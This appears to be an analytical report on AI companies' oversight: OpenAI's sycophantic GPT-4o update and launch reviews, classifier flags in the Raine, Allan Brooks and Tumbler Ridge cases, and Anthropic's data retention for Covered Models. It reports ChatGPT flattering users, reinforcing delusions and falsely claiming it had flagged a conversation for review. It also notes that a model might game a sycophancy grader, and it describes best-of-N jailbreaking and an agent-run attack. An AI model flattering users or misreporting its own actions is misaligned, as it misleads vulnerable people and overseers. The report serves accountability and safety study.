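An A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results, so a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the product rather than the users. OpenAI runs these tests on a small number of ChatGPT users after a model has gone through its safety checks. It also runs offline evaluations, which score a model's replies to fixed sets of prompts, and asks experienced staff to talk to the model in what they call "vibe checks".

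| Evidence | What it covered | Result before release | Relevance to sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | No launch test measured it |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Test users seemed to like the model | Flattery could improve all of these figures |
| Expert testers | Open-ended conversations with the model | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off | Close to the fault, but OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

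OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from test users, despite its expert testers' unease. A week later, it called that decision "the wrong call".

The review's rules made this choice likely. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mainly to track progress. A tester who disliked the model's personality could not point to a threshold it had failed. Anyone who wanted to delay the launch would have had to argue from an impression against several sets of good results.

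The A/B results were also less independent than they looked, because OpenAI had used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge the outcome. A model that has learned to earn approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy directly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that a researcher identified the risk in 2021 and that Anthropic developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. The company was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but had not yet brought that work into its launch reviews.

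### What employees told The New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their November 2025 investigation. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

The reporters describe a competition between many candidate versions of the update, which OpenAI narrowed to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores before running A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team felt that HH was off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with extravagant language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

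OpenAI's May account confirms that the A/B results were good, that testers were uneasy and that the company decided to launch anyway. It does not mention the daily return rate or the Slack channel. It lists "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure, which is consistent with the employees' version but less specific. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters on the record that the company began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. Neither said that return rates decided the April launch.

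OpenAI's account and the employees' account differ most on how clearly testers had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees described a Slack channel devoted to sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. But if the employees are right, testers had identified the problem more precisely than "slightly off" suggests, and the review process had no good way to use what they found.

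Hill and Valentino-DeVries also question whether the rollback fixed the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but the reporters identify it as GG, a late-March version, and count it among the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, publicly called too sycophantic. They write that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI has since confirmed that it adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in production, so it apparently thought that version needed some correction too.

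### How an average can improve while some users are harmed

Suppose a developer tests an update on 10,000 people, who use the old version of the chatbot an average of 3 days a week. With the new, friendlier version, 9,900 of them average 3.1 days. The other 100 have begun to believe something false, for example that they have made a great scientific discovery, and the chatbot keeps agreeing with them. They now use it every day and neglect their work and families. The overall average rises to about 3.14 days, so the update looks like a success. These figures are invented, but any average of days used would count harmful extra use as a gain in the same way.

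The 100 harmed users are 1% of the group and account for 29% of the increase. If distress had made them stop using the chatbot instead, the average would still have risen, to about 3.07 days. The developer could look for people who use the chatbot on all seven days, but many of them might simply use it for work. To tell these people from the harmed users, someone has to examine conversations or ask people how they are.

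Harms may affect far fewer than 1% of users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be seven people in a test of 10,000. Even if an update doubled the number of harmful replies those seven received, the developer would be unlikely to notice.

OpenAI already had some reason to be cautious about treating usage as a measure of benefit. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show that heavy use caused the harm, since people who are already lonely or distressed may turn to a chatbot more often, but it does mean that a rise in usage is not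 clear evidence of benefit.

In April 2025 OpenAI overruled its testers partly because the update had good A/B results. A product metric is evidence of safety only if the harm in question would make the metric worse. Technical faults often worsen response times and error rates, but flattery can raise ratings and return visits, so good results on those two metrics are not evidence against sycophancy. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that an update is sycophantic, and that good A/B results are 80% likely if it is and 50% likely if it isn't. Good results should then raise the reviewer's estimate to about 15%.

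A/B tests can still be useful for safety because they use random assignment. A developer can keep the random assignment and measure something else, such as the share of replies that are sycophantic. This requires giving a person or an automated grader access to the content of the replies, which isn't needed for product metrics.

### Changes to OpenAI's launch reviews

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to:

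- consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality formally in its safety reviews, and block launches over them even when A/B results look good;
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process and improve its offline and A/B tests;
- give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions;
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release;
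- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The clearest evidence of change came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, includes sycophancy scores from offline evaluations, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o model scored 0.145, and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. OpenAI also scored a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

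OpenAI did not have this kind of A/B evidence in April. The results still call for some caution, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. A model can learn to satisfy a grader while remaining sycophantic, much as GPT-4o had learned to satisfy its users. OpenAI reported the A/B result only as a relative reduction, so the share of replies that remained sycophantic is unknown.

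OpenAI then extended its launch tests to related harms. In October 2025 it published new sets of test conversations about sensitive subjects and made mental health and emotional reliance part of the standard safety review before a release. By May 2026 it was using simulated users who respond to the model over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that staff also checked safety during online experiments and saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. But the safety evaluations in that card do not include a separate sycophancy score, and neither do those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can no longer compare the results across releases.

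The August release also cast some doubt on OpenAI's promise about blocking launches. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke policy tripled, from 3.3% for the previous default model to 9.9% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the change statistically significant. It saw no corresponding increase in online experiments, released the model, and said it would investigate the disparity.

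This resembles the April 2025 decision, because OpenAI again had a warning from one kind of test and reassurance from live users. But this time OpenAI checked live replies for harm rather than popularity. The simulated conversations are also deliberately difficult. In its November 2025 card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explained that its offline tests approximate a worst case, while online measurements show how common a problem is in real use. GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on the self-harm test than the version of GPT-5.5 Instant that OpenAI released in May, which scored 83.9%. So the decision to release may well have been reasonable. However, OpenAI does not report how many users or replies the online check covered, and a small check could easily miss a rise in something so rare.

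OpenAI has been less consistent about communication. Its release notes for a voice update in June 2025 list known limitations, such as unexpected changes in pitch. The notes for four updates to its Instant models between February and May 2026 describe improvements but have no section on limitations. The release notes also do not mention an alpha phase for any later update. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI has kept its promise to give testers more weight, because system cards mostly report scores.

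Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and said that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The people making launch decisions therefore still had a strong reason to favor a version that brought users back, though this does not show that OpenAI weakened its launch reviews.

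### User reports after release

One could argue that the system worked. Users exposed the fault within three days, and OpenAI had restored the older model for most people within a week. No set of tests can anticipate every problem, and OpenAI says real-world use helps it find subtle ones, such as changes in tone. On this view, a developer should put less effort into predicting every fault and more into noticing them quickly and reversing them.

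In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI had intended the update to improve the length of responses. With this monitoring, OpenAI did not have to wait for a public outcry before acting.

OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a faulty default model could affect many people even if it was replaced within days. The fault was unusually easy to spot, and anyone could start a discussion by posting one good screenshot of ChatGPT praising a terrible idea. Such complaints are useful for finding a problem but much less useful for estimating how common it is. They also come mainly from people who recognise flattery. Someone who believes the chatbot's praise has no reason to complain and may well give the response a thumbs-up.

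A less obvious fault can last longer, as it did in the March version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails that month from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, confirmed that this brought the behaviour to the company's attention. OpenAI still released HH in April and then returned to the March version.

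OpenAI had far more evidence than those emails because it stored the conversations themselves. But its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not yet begun looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

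## Flagged ChatGPT conversations about suicide, psychosis and violence

During 2025, OpenAI began searching ChatGPT conversations for signs of self-harm and psychological distress. A classifier's score can help protect someone only if it is high enough to produce a flag, the flag reaches a person or an automated safeguard, and someone decides whether to offer help, ban the account or call the police. The process seems to have stopped at different points in the cases of a Californian teenager, a Canadian businessman and the town of Tumbler Ridge.

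### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated how many people show signs of three kinds of problem in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society. The table applies OpenAI's percentages to 800 million users.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
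|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one of these signs, so the total is somewhere between 1.2 million and about 3 million people a week.

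OpenAI first wrote detailed definitions of each problem, which it calls taxonomies, and had outside mental health experts review them. A team under Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, analysed a statistical sample of conversations after GPT-5's release in August, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the New York Times investigation. The percentages describe what people wrote and are not diagnoses. They may also miss some people in trouble, since OpenAI treats an isolated delusion as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania.

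The company warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the figures significantly. It expects the estimates to change as its definitions improve and its users' behaviour shifts, and says later figures may not be comparable. The post does not give the sample size or the classifier's error rates, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error.

OpenAI has since repeated that the estimates are uncertain, according to the Pulitzer Center, but doesn't appear to have replaced them. An April 2026 article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026) still used the October percentages for psychosis and suicide.

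OpenAI also used live conversations to check an update to GPT-5. It estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines became 65% less common in difficult conversations about mental health, and about 80% less common in those that suggested emotional reliance. Comparing rates this way is much easier than finding the users who need help, because a classifier that often misjudges individual users can still be useful for the comparison if its errors stay about the same before and after the update.

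### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a classifier looks for users with suicidal plans, who make up 0.15% of the total. It detects 95% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate). These error rates are invented, but they would be good for such a difficult task. The share of flags that are correct is:

(0.0015 × 0.95) ÷ (0.0015 × 0.95 + 0.9985 × 0.01) ≈ 0.125

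Only about one in eight of the classifier's flags would be correct. Among 800 million users, it would find 1.14 million of the 1.2 million people with suicidal plans and miss 60,000. It would also wrongly flag about 8 million others, perhaps including novelists, nursing students and people grieving for a friend. Psychosis and mania are about half as common, so with the same error rates only one flag in sixteen would be correct.

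OpenAI similarly explains in a footnote that even a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false positives because a stricter system would miss too many dangerous conversations.

The calculation also shows why OpenAI's estimates depend so much on method. An analyst who only counted flags would conclude that 1.14% of users had suicidal plans, more than seven times the true figure. Cutting the classifier's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.9% would then remove about 800,000 flags, even if users felt no different. To correct for such errors, a developer needs people to check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations.

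Checking all 9.1 million flags a week would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers if each flag took five minutes. They would be reading the private conversations of 8 million people who had no suicidal plans. Some of the people who did have plans might need help within hours, so even checking every flag within a week could be too slow.

The company could set a higher threshold. If this cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% but lowered sensitivity to 70%, the classifier would produce only 1.6 million flags, and about half would be correct. But it would miss 360,000 people with suicidal plans instead of 60,000.

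Another option is to have a second model check the flags before a person does. If it kept 95% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones, about 1.5 million would remain, and nearly three-quarters would be correct. Those rates are probably optimistic, because both models read the same text and could make the same mistakes, such as flagging a convincing suicide note in a novel.

Human reviewers won't always agree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies to sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Judging a user's intentions from a chat may be no easier than judging the model's replies.

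A flag needs to be more accurate when a mistaken response would do more harm. A novelist who receives an unnecessary suggestion to call a crisis line loses very little, so a developer can reasonably automate that response even if most flags are wrong. An unnecessary police visit is much more serious.

### The flags in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. His parents sued the company in August.

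Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for Adam's family, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image in his conversations and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of those, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded that Adam was 16.

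According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped any of these conversations. The lawyers contrast this with copyright, where ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for song lyrics or the full text of a book. They argue that OpenAI could have ended the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, but chose not to.

The flag counts are important evidence if they are right, but the complaint presents the scores as OpenAI's own records without explaining how the lawyers obtained them. It also refers to the Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can use. If the lawyers ran Adam's messages through that tool after his death, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not that the company had them while he was alive.

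The complaint cites OpenAI's claim that the Moderation API can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. OpenAI estimated in October that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a system that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of the time. According to the complaint, the last photograph Adam uploaded should have raised alarm but scored 0% for self-harm risk.

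The number of messages that qualify for review depends heavily on the threshold. If OpenAI had reviewed only messages with alleged scores above 90%, 23 of the 377 would have qualified. A reviewer who saw one of these alone might have thought it ambiguous, but the full history would have shown repeated discussion of suicide over several months. The lawyers argue that OpenAI was able to analyse whole conversations.

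Such an analysis would have to allow for how much people use the chatbot. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, someone who sends 300 harmless messages a day would get about 21 false flags a week, roughly the number the complaint reports for Adam in April. His case looks different because of what he wrote and the injuries he showed in photographs, which a system that only counted flags could miss.

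OpenAI replied in a court filing on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and other risk factors dating from several years before he used it. According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI's lawyers also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and people he trusted. The company counted more than 100 times that the chatbot told him to seek help.

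This reply could be accurate without answering the family's point about monitoring, because ChatGPT can recommend a crisis line a hundred times without anyone at OpenAI learning that a particular teenager is in danger. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the company's investigators were not yet looking for self-harm, so probably no team was reviewing any flags on Adam's messages.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The chatbot might correctly suggest a hotline at first but eventually give an answer that broke the rules. OpenAI also admitted that its classifier sometimes underestimates the severity of content, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*, a summary of press coverage.

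In the complaint, the lawyers also cite the GPT-5 system card as evidence that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed this weakness. GPT-4o had scored 100% on single questions about self-harm instructions, but it scored 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had mostly tested GPT-4o one question at a time, although some of the gap could be because one set of questions was harder.

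The amended complaint accuses OpenAI of intentional misconduct instead of the reckless indifference alleged in the original. According to TIME, the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew about the risks and disregarded them, and the change could increase any damages. The Raines have asked for a jury trial. Futurism counts more than 20 individual lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for psychological harm, injury or death, and reports that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o in response to the litigation.

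### Steven Adler's test of OpenAI's classifiers

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in 2025 believing he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula. ChatGPT encouraged him throughout a conversation of more than a million words. He came out of the delusion with help from Google's Gemini.

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, obtained the transcript and published an analysis that October. He used public classifiers that OpenAI had developed for its research with MIT to rate qualities such as how readily ChatGPT agreed with its user. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. The sample was 200 messages, according to All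 Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions*, a rewrite of another outlet's report.

Adler told Fortune that these classifiers could detect ChatGPT's excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). OpenAI had built a tool to study this kind of behaviour but apparently did not use it to protect the person in the conversation. Landymore notes only that the company had not said whether it was using the classifiers.

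Adler's test shows that the classifiers respond strongly to a conversation now recognized as harmful. It is much weaker evidence that they would work as an alarm, because he knew in advance that this conversation had gone wrong. A chatbot might also agree with most of what a user says in a harmless conversation, such as one about planning a birthday party. Before relying on these scores, OpenAI would need to know how often ordinary conversations produce similar ones, and the base-rate problem would still apply.

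Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. According to Adler, the staff sent mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the Trust & Safety team. This failure is harder to excuse than overlooking a classifier score, because Brooks had identified himself and explained the problem, so nobody had to search hundreds of millions of accounts for him.

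ChatGPT made matters worse by falsely claiming to have reported the conversation itself. When Brooks demanded proof, it told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that OpenAI staff would review the session. ChatGPT could not send a conversation for human review or see whether an automated system had flagged one. Adler found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the feature since he left, and the company confirmed it had not. A user who believes such a claim may stop looking for help elsewhere.

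OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress, strengthened its safeguards and begun encouraging breaks during long sessions. Adler recommended more support staff, better use of the company's safety tools and gentle prompts to start a new chat when a conversation gets very long.

Adler also wants companies to publish data on such problems regularly. According to Futurism, he argued in a New York Times essay that OpenAI was not doing enough about its users' mental health crises. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu discusses Adler's call for more disclosure and the limits of companies' self-reported figures.

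Regular publication would help because a single estimate cannot show whether the problem is growing. It would also make it harder for a company to release only favourable figures. But if OpenAI changes its definitions between reports, the change itself may produce an apparent improvement. The company could check for this by applying both the old and the new method to the same sample. It could also publish its error rates and let an outside researcher check some of the classifications.

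### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection systems identified a ChatGPT account belonging to a young person in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff investigated the account for possible violent intentions and banned it, and the company considered telling the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

About a dozen employees joined the discussion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Standard summarises. Some thought the messages indicated real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. The leaders decided not to. The classifier had worked and employees had taken its flag seriously, but those who wanted to act did not have the authority to call the police.

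On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then killed five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that police found her dead at the school from an apparently self-inflicted wound. Another 27 people were injured.

OpenAI said that the account's activity in June had not met its threshold for referral, which news reports describe slightly differently. Seek Your Sounds quotes the company as requiring a risk that was both "imminent and credible", while The Standard refers to a "credible or imminent plan". A credible threat with no date attached could meet the second threshold but would not meet the first. OpenAI has not published the messages, so outsiders cannot judge whether it applied either threshold correctly.

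OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, as the force confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI called this proactive. But the provincial government says that OpenAI's representatives attended a previously arranged meeting with its officials the day after the shooting, did not mention the shooter's account, and asked for the RCMP's contact details a day later. The representatives may not have known about the account during the meeting, which would mean the information had not spread quickly inside the company.

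OpenAI later disclosed that the shooter had a second ChatGPT account. Banning an account does nothing about the person's intentions and may not keep them off the service. It can also leave the developer with less information, because the person's later messages come from a new account with no history of flags. OpenAI would have had to connect the two accounts to see that someone it had banned over possible violence was still using ChatGPT.

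### New rules for referral

OpenAI executives met Canadian ministers in Ottawa on 24 February, and the ministers described the meeting as disappointing. Two days later, OpenAI said that under its changed policies it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages to the police, and it promised further steps to address the government's concerns, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

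OpenAI wrote in a letter to the government that it would refer the account "if it were discovered today". *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, a news story from that week, reports that the office of Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, was reviewing the letter and would say more within days.

The immediate change was therefore to OpenAI's own rules. A company can change its rules more quickly than a parliament can pass a law, but it can also reverse them without anyone's approval. If Canada wanted a lasting duty to refer, it would have to decide which threats count, which companies the duty covers, and what happens to a report that turns out to be wrong.

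Sam Altman later told the town he was deeply sorry that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", DW reports.

OpenAI's assurance about the June account is also limited evidence that the new rule works, because after an attack it is easy to write a rule that would have caught the attacker. To judge the rule, outsiders would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI refers to the police under it, and how many of those belong to people who pose a danger.

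### Earlier referral and the objection from privacy

Supporters of earlier referral to the police can cite the Tumbler Ridge case. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* emphasises that employees reviewed the activity, that some wanted to contact the police and that the leadership overruled them. The firm also represents the Raine family, so it has an interest in showing that OpenAI ignores warnings. But the argument for earlier referral doesn't depend on the firm's motives. A developer sees only a person's chats, whereas the police may know about earlier incidents or weapons in the home, so a message that looks ambiguous to the developer might look much more serious to them.

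A missed referral is also a worse mistake than a wrongful one, because it may lead to several deaths rather than embarrassment and fear. On this view, requiring a threat to be "imminent" is a poor standard for a company that sees only a user's messages, because someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot the date. The Tumbler Ridge shooting came almost eight months after the ban, so the danger in June may have been real but not imminent.

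OpenAI's main objection to referrals is that they can harm the people referred. It has said that it tries to avoid over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing, especially for a young person. Privacy also matters for safety, because people tell ChatGPT things they have not told anyone else, and some might stop if they thought an employee could pass their words to the police. They would then lose whatever help the chatbot offered, and OpenAI would have no chance to notice a real danger.

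Violence of this kind is also far rarer than suicidal planning. Suppose 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million users are planning a killing, and a classifier flags nearly all of them but also wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It would produce 80,000 false flags, about a thousand for every correct one. Automatic referral would therefore be indefensible even with a much better classifier than any developer is likely to have.

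But this calculation is a weaker argument against referring accounts after human review. About a dozen employees had discussed the Tumbler Ridge account, and very few accounts can receive that much attention. The relevant figure is the share of accounts reaching this stage that belong to people who go on to attack someone. OpenAI is best placed to find this out because it knows how many such discussions it has had, although it may never learn what most of the users did afterwards.

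Suppose there are 1,000 such accounts in a year, one belongs to someone who will kill eight people unless stopped, and a police visit has a 50% chance of preventing the attack. Referring all 1,000 to the police would save four lives on average, but it would also mean visits to 999 people who would not have killed anyone. Many people would accept that trade. If there were 100,000 such accounts, far fewer people would accept it, and some of the visits might themselves end in violence.

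One example, which Nolan also describes, is the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective disorder. Through his conversations with ChatGPT, Taylor came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. In April 2025 he told the chatbot that he planned violence and intended to make the police shoot him. The same day, his father called the police after an altercation, hoping they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot and killed him.

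Taylor's case shows that contacting the police can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. But he had stated his intentions in the chat, and officers who knew about them might have approached him differently. A referral that included those messages could have been more useful than an ordinary emergency call.

OpenAI has treated danger to others differently from danger to oneself. In August 2025 it said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In the Raine complaint, the plaintiffs argue that any reasonable system would have alerted the authorities to Adam's condition.

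Developers have options between doing nothing and calling the police. OpenAI now lets parents receive alerts if their children indicate plans to harm themselves, and it has discussed connecting users with licensed therapists through ChatGPT. An alert to a parent is less intrusive than a police visit, though it could be harmful if the parent is part of the problem. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert quoted in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*, says that AI lacks the nuanced understanding needed to recognise psychological distress, but that human moderation would raise privacy concerns. A company that acts on such conversations has to accept some of both problems, and the case for having a person read the conversation first is stronger when the action is more serious.

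## Thirty-day retention for the strongest Claude models and the customers who objected

In the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI had stored the conversations, and the difficulty was deciding who should read them and act. When a business customer has zero data retention (ZDR), the developer usually has no stored conversations to read. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended ZDR for its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and began retaining their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Many customers objected, and by late November Anthropic had begun letting some of them hold the data themselves.

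### Misuse that no single request shows

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the first Covered Models. Anthropic uses this label for a model whose abilities, in areas such as software engineering or cybersecurity, go well beyond those of earlier generations and make misuse more dangerous. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six by 24 November: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Any customer can use Fable, but only approved partners can use Mythos. The two share an underlying model in versions 5 and 5.1, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology.

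The new rule affected organisations with zero data retention, whose requests Anthropic had been checking one at a time. It changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored, or for businesses on its ordinary terms.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which someone tries hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, as an example of what checks on individual requests miss. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Each failed attempt might look like an ordinary refused request, but cross-request monitoring could pick out the near-duplicates after a few dozen if the earlier ones were still stored.

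Attackers can also divide a job into tasks that look harmless individually. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts. Some attackers use credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without knowing what normal traffic looks like. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The operation fits this pattern, but Anthropic reported it in September, so it was not part of the public case for the June rule.

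OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the same problem and adds a risk from the model itself, which might continue a task after its user has told it to stop. To recognise this, a monitoring system has to connect the user's instruction with what the model did later.

These are good reasons to keep data for some time, but none of them explains why Anthropic chose 30 days. If an attacker spread the work evenly over ten weeks, Anthropic would never hold more than about 43% of it at once, unless an early part had already been flagged.

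### Who may read the retained data

According to Anthropic, none of its staff can read retained conversations by default. Only a small set of approved reviewers can get access, through a controlled process that may begin when, for example, an automated system flags the content. Anthropic records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter or suppress. It deletes the data automatically after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged the data or the law requires it to keep them. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data.

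The words "for example" suggest that reviewers may be able to gain access without a flag. The length of retention is also unclear, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes 30 days as a minimum, while Amazon's documentation describes retention for "up to 30 days". A law firm that has promised a client that it will delete material by a certain date would need to know which is right.

A tamper-proof log can show who opened a conversation, but somebody has to check whether that person had a good reason. Anthropic's article on retention does not name an outside auditor or explain how the log works. In July 2026, the article referred readers to a technical white paper in Anthropic's Trust Center, where the company publishes security documents. The October version no longer mentions the white paper, though it still refers administrators to the Trust Center for help with their settings.

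### Where the data went on other companies' clouds

Many businesses use Claude through a cloud company, and some had chosen that route to keep their data away from Anthropic. According to InfoQ (2026), prompts and outputs for every earlier model on Amazon Bedrock stayed within Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and the model's developer never saw them. This guarantee had helped Bedrock pass customers' legal reviews and security questionnaires.

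To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to select "provider_data_share", the only setting that worked with the model. In its launch post of 9 June, AWS warned that their data would then "leave AWS's data and security boundary", but Anthropic's support article said that Bedrock customers' retained data stayed in AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, pointed out the conflict that week and suggested that both statements could be true if the data sat on AWS storage while Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there.

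Amazon then changed its terms. On 16 June, AWS documentation still required data sharing for both models. By 1 September, Amazon had added a setting, "aws_review", under which its own staff review the data inside the AWS boundary, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of Amazon's launch announcement. By 23 October, AWS's *Data retention* described the June setting as "legacy" and stated that Bedrock does not share content with model providers "today". This does not establish what happened to any data customers submitted under the earlier terms.

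Anthropic may have retained little data at first. It withdrew both models on 12 June, after a US export directive barred foreign nationals from using them, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026). The early terms had therefore applied for only three days before the withdrawal.

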